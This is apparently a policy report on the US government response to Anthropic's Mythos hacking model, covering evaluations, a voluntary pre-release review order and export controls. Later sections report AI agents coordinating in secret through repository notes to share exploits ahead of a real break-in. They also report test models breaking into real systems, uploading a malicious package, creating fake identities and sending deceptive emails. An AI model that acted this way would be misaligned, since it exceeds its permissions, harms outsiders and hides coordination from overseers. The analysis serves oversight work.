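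The newer version that Anthropic supplied finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, two models that both had a 45% success rate would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement, since no model had solved it before.

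Other developers were close behind. On 7 April, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, estimated that comparable models from other companies were six to 18 months away. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported his estimate and also that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later, going by the dates in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026).

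The AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as the early version of Mythos Preview had. GPT-5.5 also solved five of the institute's six longest separate cyber tasks every time under a tight computing limit, and the sixth every time without that limit. On 7 May OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work.

Both models were ahead of the institute's trend for cyber capabilities, and it could not tell whether they were part of a new, faster trend or an isolated break.

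METR's results were less dramatic. It tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* puts this estimate on METR's existing trend and the estimate for 80% success modestly above it. So the jump appears to have been larger in hacking than in software work generally, although both organisations' tests were close to the limit of what they could measure.

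### Warnings to Washington

Anthropic was warning a government that was trying to stop using its products. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out its tools, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Expect more cybersecurity executive orders soon, national cyber director says* (2026).

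Officials still heard about the model in advance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 April that the warnings had come at least a month earlier. The government therefore had at least nine days' notice of the announcement, and probably about four weeks. Anthropic also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian systems such as banks and power plants. The company would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon.

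Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of technology companies about AI security a week before the announcement, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes an April call that may have been the same conversation. On the call, Vance told the executives that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments weren't equipped to defend.

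On 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the country's largest banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks and were taking precautions. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, which made it easier to gather them quickly.

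Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. He also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". But Graham told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, and that it chose the limited launch after feedback from a smaller group of early users. If Graham is right, Anthropic took the most important precaution of the spring on its own initiative.

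### Who was in charge and who had the model

The White House chose Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to coordinate its response. Congress had created his office in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across the government. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) points out that the law gave the director many duties but little independent power, so the director's influence depends on the president's confidence.

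Cairncross had that confidence but no technical background. Four officials and five industry representatives told Politico that they doubted his expertise or urgency (*National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort*, 2026). One question his office sent to companies before a meeting was "What is the most effective role for the government?" The office had about three dozen staff, compared with nearly 100 under Biden. The critics were anonymous, and some may have wanted the job for their own departments, but the staff shortage would have constrained any director.

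Bessent became a second centre of policymaking. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* traces his interest in AI partly to fears for the payment system. Officials told E&E News that Bessent was unhappy with the pace of the response and disagreed with Cairncross about who was responsible for what.

Federal agencies had uneven access to the model. The NSA was using it by mid-April, Axios reported in *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), although its parent department had declared Anthropic a risk. CISA did not have access, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which adds that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce and that its acting director had told Congress its resources were "more limited than I would like".

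| Organisation | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| NSA | Using the model |
| CAISI | Reportedly testing it |
| UK AISI | Had tested it and published results |
| Treasury | Negotiating for access |
| CISA | Briefed, but without access |

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, about two months after the announcement. An official told Defense One that even then, Cairncross's office had not set clear rules for using the model (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026).

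Relations with Anthropic had begun to improve by then. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on 17 April. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

### The dispute over wider access

In late April, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to the model, which roughly 50 already had. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gives the planned total as 120 companies.

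Officials hesitated to widen access partly because more users means more chances for the model to reach someone who would misuse it. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* also reports a more practical objection, that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors and would have to wait for more. A company spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint", quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

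Some of the organisations waiting for access ran critical digital infrastructure. By objecting, the government was asking Anthropic to keep a defensive tool from the kind of operator Vance had said was unprepared. By June, Anthropic had nevertheless extended the programme to more companies and to other countries.

### The draft order on testing before release

Meanwhile, Cairncross's office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test the security of models before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said this work had begun before Mythos Preview appeared. In early May, news broke of a broader measure, an executive order that could give the government a role in vetting all new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to each model but no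 power to block it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

A 16-page draft was circulating by 5 May, the day CAISI announced its new testing agreements. The next day, Hassett told an interviewer that AI models might have to be proved safe before release, as new drugs are. That evening, Wiles distanced the White House from the idea, writing that the administration would empower innovators, not bureaucracy. Bailey (2026) calls the episode whiplash in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*.

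The work then slowed, which Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) attributed to disagreement among officials and the time taken up by Trump's summit in China. Other agencies had raised so many privacy and legal objections to the first draft that, according to Politico's sources, the administration effectively scrapped it. On 13 May, in a letter published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), House members asked Cairncross for a plan to handle the coming surge in reported flaws and to give trusted defenders wider access to the models.

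Later that month, Trump called off the signing of a new version of the order a few hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, had reportedly argued that developers were already cooperating and that the order might slow American companies while their lead over China was narrow. Frazier adds that neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance. Trump signed an order on 2 June, 56 days after Anthropic's announcement.

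### Was it a surprise?

Bailey argues that the administration was partly to blame for being caught "flat-footed" by a capability jump, because a developer will find it hard to give the government a clear picture of what is coming if the government has formally labelled that developer a security risk. The events of March only partly support this, since Anthropic did warn officials and the NSA did get the model. The label caused more trouble afterwards, when civilian agencies wanted a product they had been ordered to stop using.

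The danger was also familiar. In October 2024, 17 months before Mythos Preview appeared, Biden had ordered the NSA to develop rapid classified tests of models' hacking ability. Britain's institute had published models' rising scores on cyber tests in December 2025. The publicly available Opus 4.6 had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, and China had already used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations. Bengio had warned before Anthropic's announcement that AI was starting to discover unknown flaws in large numbers, according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations. *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, therefore calls the model "one signal in a broader trajectory".

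A presidential order with a deadline and measurements that had been rising for two years are harder to discount than commentators' warnings about hacking. People had warned about many dangers from AI, and the commentators' warnings about hacking may stand out only because they came true.

Almost nobody foresaw how fast the last stage would be. A month earlier, Anthropic's researchers had described their previous model as weak at exploiting vulnerabilities. The new model exceeded the British trend, and Graham expected rivals to need at least six months. Evan Peña, a founder of Armadin, a security company whose product uses AI to break into customers' systems, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that models had improved faster than he expected (*How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington*). So officials could have known that such a model was coming, but not that it would come in April 2026.

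METR tested the model in March, UK AISI tested it before deployment, and CAISI was reportedly testing it by 21 April. Governments evidently could examine a new model quickly, but their tests were poorly matched to officials' questions. Vance wanted to know about hospitals and water plants, and bank regulators wanted to know about the financial system. The British simulations had no defenders, so they could show that the model was dangerous to a weakly protected network but could show little about the danger to a large bank. CAISI's analysis may have covered more, but the agency did not answer when asked whether it would publish it.

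The American government was weakest at acting on what it knew. Some of the damage predated the warning, because the administration had already cut CISA, the staff of the cyber director's office, and the National Security Council, which might otherwise have shared the work. Officials knew by the end of March that the model could help attackers, yet CISA waited until June to use it, and in May the White House was still arguing over what a review should include. Officials had no agreed rule linking a test result to an action, and a better test in March would not have supplied one. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting such rules in advance.

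Bailey calls the difficulty "fundamentally an information problem" and wants earlier and more structured reports from developers, along with a stronger CAISI. Earlier reports would help, but in this case the information arrived weeks before the announcement and few people were ready to use it. The money and staff Bailey wants for CAISI, and the faster access for CISA, would have helped more.

The response looks better when judged by its first days. Bessent and Powell met with the bank chiefs on the day of the announcement. The Hill's *Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026) describes leaders in several agencies at work within days of hearing about the model. Senior officials could arrange these things with phone calls. The slow parts needed technical staff, legal drafting or an agreement between departments, all of which a government can arrange in advance.

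Some people thought Washington was doing too much. Sacks said people were treating the model as an existential threat, and that it was not one as long as they used AI to strengthen their security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". OpenAI was about to release a similar model, but his complaint had some basis, since Anthropic had disclosed details of only a small fraction of the flaws. If the sceptics were right, two months of delay did little harm. The British results count against the strongest version of this view, because many organisations have weakly defended networks, and a model that can take over such a network unaided is a practical danger to them.

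An article in Lawfare argued for treating the episode as a rehearsal. A government that does not prepare for the next jump may overreact because a crackdown is its only option, or may have no option except to accept the model. The article's first example of a future jump is in biology, where AI trained for research might also help someone deliberately cause an outbreak.

### What the limited release achieved

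Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provides the clearest evidence that holding the model back helped defenders. Almost a hundred of its engineers put aside other work to deal with what Mythos Preview found, and one Firefox release fixed 271 flaws. According to Bailey, the team fixed more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. Anyone who installed the update was protected from those flaws before the public could buy access to a model of this kind.

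Mozilla is well staffed and can update its users' software automatically, but for software in general, finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. By 7 April, the makers of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found. Anthropic had professionals check the reports before sending them on, partly to avoid swamping the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. The checks made the reports more useful but added to the delay.

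In April, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a Bloomberg report that outsiders had used the model despite the restriction. They had reportedly guessed its online location and used one person's access through a contractor. The group wanted to play with the model, not attack anyone, but a hostile government could have tried the same thing.

People also disagreed about who should choose the defenders. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune it was striking that so much depended on a few private actors who are not accountable to the public. Some open-source developers argued that Anthropic should release the model to everybody so every defender could use it. That would have helped small organisations that were not on the list, but it would also have given attackers the model while over 99% of the flaws were still open. Because an attacker needs only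 one flaw, limiting access was probably safer in April.

How long the choice delayed access to similar skills depends on the attacker. GPT-5.5 arrived about two weeks later, but OpenAI could refuse or cut off users, which nobody can do with an open-weight model. UK AISI later estimated that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, which would put one with similar skills between August and November 2026. Rosen and Covino put China's AI developers seven to eight months behind the American frontier, which suggests November or December.

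Defenders could use those months only if they heard about the flaws. Rosen and Covino argue that limited release gives defenders an advantage only when agencies also share what the model finds, quickly and securely, so that others can patch. Banks, utilities and hospitals usually look to CISA for such information, but CISA did not have the model for the first two of those months.

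## The June 2026 executive order and the voluntary 30-day review

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Trump signed the three-page Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and invited developers to let the government examine their strongest models early.

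### What the order asks of agencies and developers

Much of the order is about defence. CISA had to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Vance had worried about similar organisations in April. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and prioritise patches. The White House launched a clearinghouse in mid-July, roughly two weeks after the deadline, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for one in 2027.

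Section 3 sets up the review of new models, in four steps.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
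4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. The wording does not make clear whether the determination covers the threshold, the status of each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover both. CAISI is involved only indirectly, through the requirement that the lead agencies consult its parent body, NIST.

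The 30 days in the order end when a model is released to trusted partners, which may be before its public release, although people often describe them as ending at public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners on 7 April, so under the order the government could have had access from 8 March, about when officials first heard of the model. If Anthropic's smaller group of early users also counted as trusted partners, the period would have started earlier. The order says "up to" 30 days, however, so a developer that offered three days would still comply.

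Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It leaves officials' powers under other laws untouched, so it does not guarantee that the government will never block a release. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump called off the signing planned for 21 May, saying he feared the order would weaken American companies' lead over China, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

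The order he then signed was nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The White House added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, and it cut the maximum period of access from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

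The British institute's testing schedule gives an idea of what each period would allow.

| Access | Tests that would fit |
|---|---|
| 14 days | Automated tests, with checking and reporting |
| 30 days | Automated tests, then one to two weeks of manual elicitation |
| 90 days | Both of these, then several weeks of expert red-teaming |

The cut from 90 days to 30 does the most harm when a model may pose a danger that nobody has built a test for. In the earlier illustration, a standing team needed 40 days to build a new test and 30 to run it. With 90 days of access, the team would finish 20 days before the trusted partners got the model, but with 30 it would finish 40 days after. Thirty days may well be enough for a familiar danger with tests ready to run.

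### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days later Trump signed the national security memorandum that replaced Biden's NSM-25. The White House ordered standard test methods and gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and the NSA until 3 October to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships are mainly meant to protect American models from theft and from "distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs. They may include joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff.

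The memorandum also calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems. This reserve could be very useful for rapid testing, because a small agency can't employ a specialist in every subject. The memorandum does not require companies to submit new commercial models for testing.

### What is known of the August framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and work with developers to design a framework for the voluntary review. A White House official said the framework was finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the finished version with a larger group of companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that day that the administration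 did not intend to publish it.

Most public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies review the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. The officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would release.

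Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds. Developers can't recall these models after release, so the case for testing them beforehand is stronger than it is for closed models. There are practical reasons for the exclusion. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and a voluntary American programme is unlikely to get early access to them. Nvidia, whose chief executive campaigns for open models, also had staff at the meetings. But the exclusion covers American open-weight models too, and their developers could have agreed to tests.

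It doesn't necessarily help those developers either. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

The companies most likely to have covered models were willing to take part. In early June, OpenAI promised to comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Later that month, the White House was pressing Meta to join a review that OpenAI and Google had already entered (Hale, 2026, *White House calls on Meta to submit AI models for review*). Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the August meeting (AI Now Institute, *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*). Nolan reports that the companies there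 agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements.

It is less clear which models have gone through the review. Officials were already evaluating models before August, and Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that the framework would probably mirror that work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an earlier, improvised version in June and July. In September a senior American official said the policy was to test every new frontier model before allies get access, which suggests that the September releases went through some review. The government has published no list of reviewed models and no results, so outsiders can't tell whether any review has found a danger or changed a release.

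### Which parts need to be secret

The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark. A realistic hacking test may contain unpatched software flaws or techniques that the NSA uses against foreign networks. Developers could also train models on published questions, a problem CAISI avoided by keeping PortBench private. The threshold is also sensitive, because a company that knew it exactly could aim just below it, and a foreign government could learn what level of skill worries the NSA.

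These reasons apply less well to the rest of the programme.

| Part of the review | Reason for secrecy | Cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Publication would help attackers and spoil the test | Outside experts can't find mistakes |
| Threshold | Developers could aim just below it | Developers can't plan without asking |
| Rules for access and handling | Weak, apart from some security details | Companies outside the meetings can't prepare |
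| Criteria for trusted partners | Weak | Nobody can check for favouritism |
| Results | Details of flaws could help attackers | Defenders and the public get no warning |

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. When Axios asked about this in August, a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Governments don't publicise most of their papers, but this one contains the rules for companies taking part in a national programme. Officials could have published the framework and kept the benchmark and threshold secret.

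Secrecy also causes problems inside participating companies. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post, includes the complaint that most staff at AI laboratories lack security clearances. The engineers who know a model best may therefore not be able to find out why the government considers it dangerous, which would make the danger harder to fix.

The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about mistakes. If the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside the process can catch an error. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests in their secure facilities, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have suitable staff and do not depend on AI companies for money. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes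 the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the developers.

### The end of CAISI's public reports

In June, within about a week of the order, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. Mahasenan's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026) reported that testing would continue but the results would stay inside government. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributed the instruction to Cairncross, the national cyber director. Both articles come from minor outlets, and neither says whether CAISI may still publish summaries.

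A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help people repeat the attack, so some restriction is reasonable. But a complete halt to publication would also block warnings that help defenders, such as the one Britain's cyber agency issued based on UK AISI's Zero Energy results. Under the reported rule, CAISI could pass such a warning to other agencies, but not to a hospital or a small software company.

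### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked four government bodies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to see federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its lawyers argued in *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the secret review.

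The first records arrived quickly, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out. The records still showed that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken part in the discussions.

In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining the clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement that month, but that the government then declined to produce the key documents. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records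 on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists each record without revealing its contents.

The index confirms that a finished document exists, a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberations or legal advice. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or only parts of it may be classified, though the government said it could not separate out anything fit for release. The exemption for deliberations fits a draft better than a finished policy.

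More than two dozen organisations on the left and the right have called in a letter for the White House to release its AI framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). On the day of the August meeting, Senate Democrats had complained about unpredictable policy, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained unanswered, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

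### Voluntary review under pressure

The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary programme will miss models if major developers decline to join, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* expresses regret that the White House built a government benchmark for dangerous ability, which a compulsory system would need, and then ruled out such a system.

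Other critics think the programme is already compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only, because the Commerce Department had shown in June what could happen to a company that displeased the government. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, also calls it de facto licensing. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) supported the order but warned, on the day it was signed, that the review process could become gatekeeping that favours established companies.

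Both complaints can be right. No law requires a company to submit a model, so the government can't count on seeing one, but a company that refuses can't be sure the government will leave it alone, because no public rule protects it. A White House official told CNBC in July that the administration does not approve releases. If that is true, publishing the framework would be an easy way to support the claim.

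The voluntary approach let officials get a review running within months, while major laws usually take years. It also lets them change the procedure as they learn, although companies can't plan around rules that change in private.

### Dangers other than hacking

The order defines a covered frontier model by its cyber ability alone. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Based on the leaks, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, thinks the framework misses many of the main concerns about AI safety.

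The reported reference to "national security risks" might cover biology, but developers can't be sure without a definition. A better reply is that CAISI already tests for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements. Models also often improve in several fields at once, so the government may examine a biologically dangerous model because it is also good at hacking. This leaves a gap for specialised models, such as one trained mainly on biological data, which could be dangerous without writing software.

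The narrow scope helped the agencies meet a 60-day deadline. Testing whether an exploit works is far easier than testing whether advice about a pathogen would work, and the evidence of danger was strongest for hacking. The order sets no date for adding other subjects.

### Models that companies use before release

The order lets a company consult the government about a model "under development", but the government gets access at most 30 days before the company gives the model to trusted partners. The company might have used the model internally for months by then, and it would have no obligation to the government for a model it never meant to release.

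A review that began 30 days before release might have started after the damage from OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face was done. At a security conference in August, two OpenAI researchers traced the incident back to early May, when AI agents evaluating an unreleased model were struggling with security tasks. According to Nolan, the agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and these gradually became a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

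One leaked provision could narrow the gap. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and Nolan takes this to mean the developer's staff. If that is right, the government would restrict internal use for up to 30 days. The phrase could also refer to government employees, since the order calls for protection against insiders who might leak a model. Either way, the provision would not affect the months before the review.

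Officials had a sound reason to ask for nearly finished models. A test on an early copy can give false reassurance, as UK AISI found with Mythos Preview. The government could still run cheap automated tests when a company first uses a model internally and save deeper tests for the final version. But each extra test needs staff and secure computers, and the order relies on the agencies' existing budgets.

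### Whether the review slows American companies

Trump's reason for cancelling the May signing still has supporters, and the harm from a review can be estimated. UK AISI put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a review that delayed a release by the full 30 days would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. The actual delay may be much shorter, because a company can prepare its launch while the government tests the model.

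The delay also does not accumulate from one model to the next. If every release comes 30 days late, the company's tenth model is 30 days late, not 300. But if staff may not use a model during its review, a company that relies on each model to help build its successor could lose up to 30 days of that help every time, and those losses would accumulate. The ambiguous sentence about employees therefore matters a good deal to developers as well as to safety advocates.

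A large developer can afford lawyers, cleared staff and regular meetings in Washington, while a start-up that has never seen the framework does not know whether its next model would qualify or how long a review might take. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, which would spare them the work but also keep them out of the discussions that shape the rules.

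### Tests that attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, several evaluations of hacking ability harmed outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers might have installed it.

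Anthropic blamed both the mistake and the models' behaviour, which it judged misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The models' behaviour makes the failure harder to fix than a wrong network setting, because a tester who relies on a model to detect problems has no other safeguard.

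Nolan describes similar events elsewhere.

| Who ran the test | Model | How it reached real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models | Configuration mistake | Broke into outside systems |
| Irregular, a testing company, for Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Configuration mistake | Broke into a company and made unauthorised changes |
| UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Testers allowed internet access | Took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations |

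Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions in the British case. They included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. UK AISI stressed that they came from a few connected behaviours, so fewer separate things went wrong than the number suggests.

The features that make such tests informative also make them dangerous. Testers switch off a model's safeguards, and they may connect it to the internet because real attackers would. A government running the 30-day review faces the same choice, with less time to check its set-up. The conditions listed in the order mostly protect the developer's model and secrets. The high-security environment in the leaked framework should also help contain a model, especially if it has no outside connection. However, testers can't see everything a model could do on the internet if it is cut off from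 it.

Another difficulty is that the order does not require the American agencies to report an accident in a classified test to anyone outside government. UK AISI published an account of its own accident and repairs, so other testers could learn from them.

### Proposals for compulsory testing

The developers have asked for more than the order provides. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls the order an important step but argues that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments" and proposes a permanent federal framework.

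Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went into more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause in AI development.

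The plan addresses the internal-deployment gap because the waiting period would begin before a model started doing AI research, whether or not the company planned to release it. Evaluators on site could also notice trouble during training. In the earlier illustration, testers needed 70 days to build a new test, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would give them enough time, or nearly enough. The plan's main weakness is the phrase "much stronger", because somebody would have to measure the gain before the wait began, and METR already finds such measurements increasingly difficult.

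*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company or industry shapes rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can pay for assessments that a smaller competitor would struggle to afford. But a threshold based on model ability would spare most small companies, and the power to block training would affect Anthropic and its closest rivals first. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by having independent experts set the threshold and publishing the reasons for it.

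In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the strongest models under civilian leadership. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors in the House, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would still need the NSA's knowledge of hacking. Biden's 2024 memorandum dealt with this by dividing the work between civilian testers and the NSA.

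The Center for American Progress regards the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at the right kind of law, one that would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. Such a law would also require disclosure and access to the courts, and might let Congress overrule the president's decision. Officials would then have a way to act on an alarming test result, which they lacked in April, and the developer would have a way to challenge them.

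The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing. The Service advises Congress to consider questions the order leaves open, including which organisations should do the technical work and with what resources.

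## The restrictions on Mythos and GPT-5.6 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order for a voluntary review, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. The NSA and its partners had not yet finished the classified benchmark that was supposed to identify models needing special care.

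| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells Bessent about a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 24 June | Altman tells OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 will have a limited release |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected partners use Mythos 5, and OpenAI begins its limited release |
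| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### How Fable 5 came down

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Fable 5, the version for the public, relied partly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. When they blocked a question about hacking, an older model answered instead.

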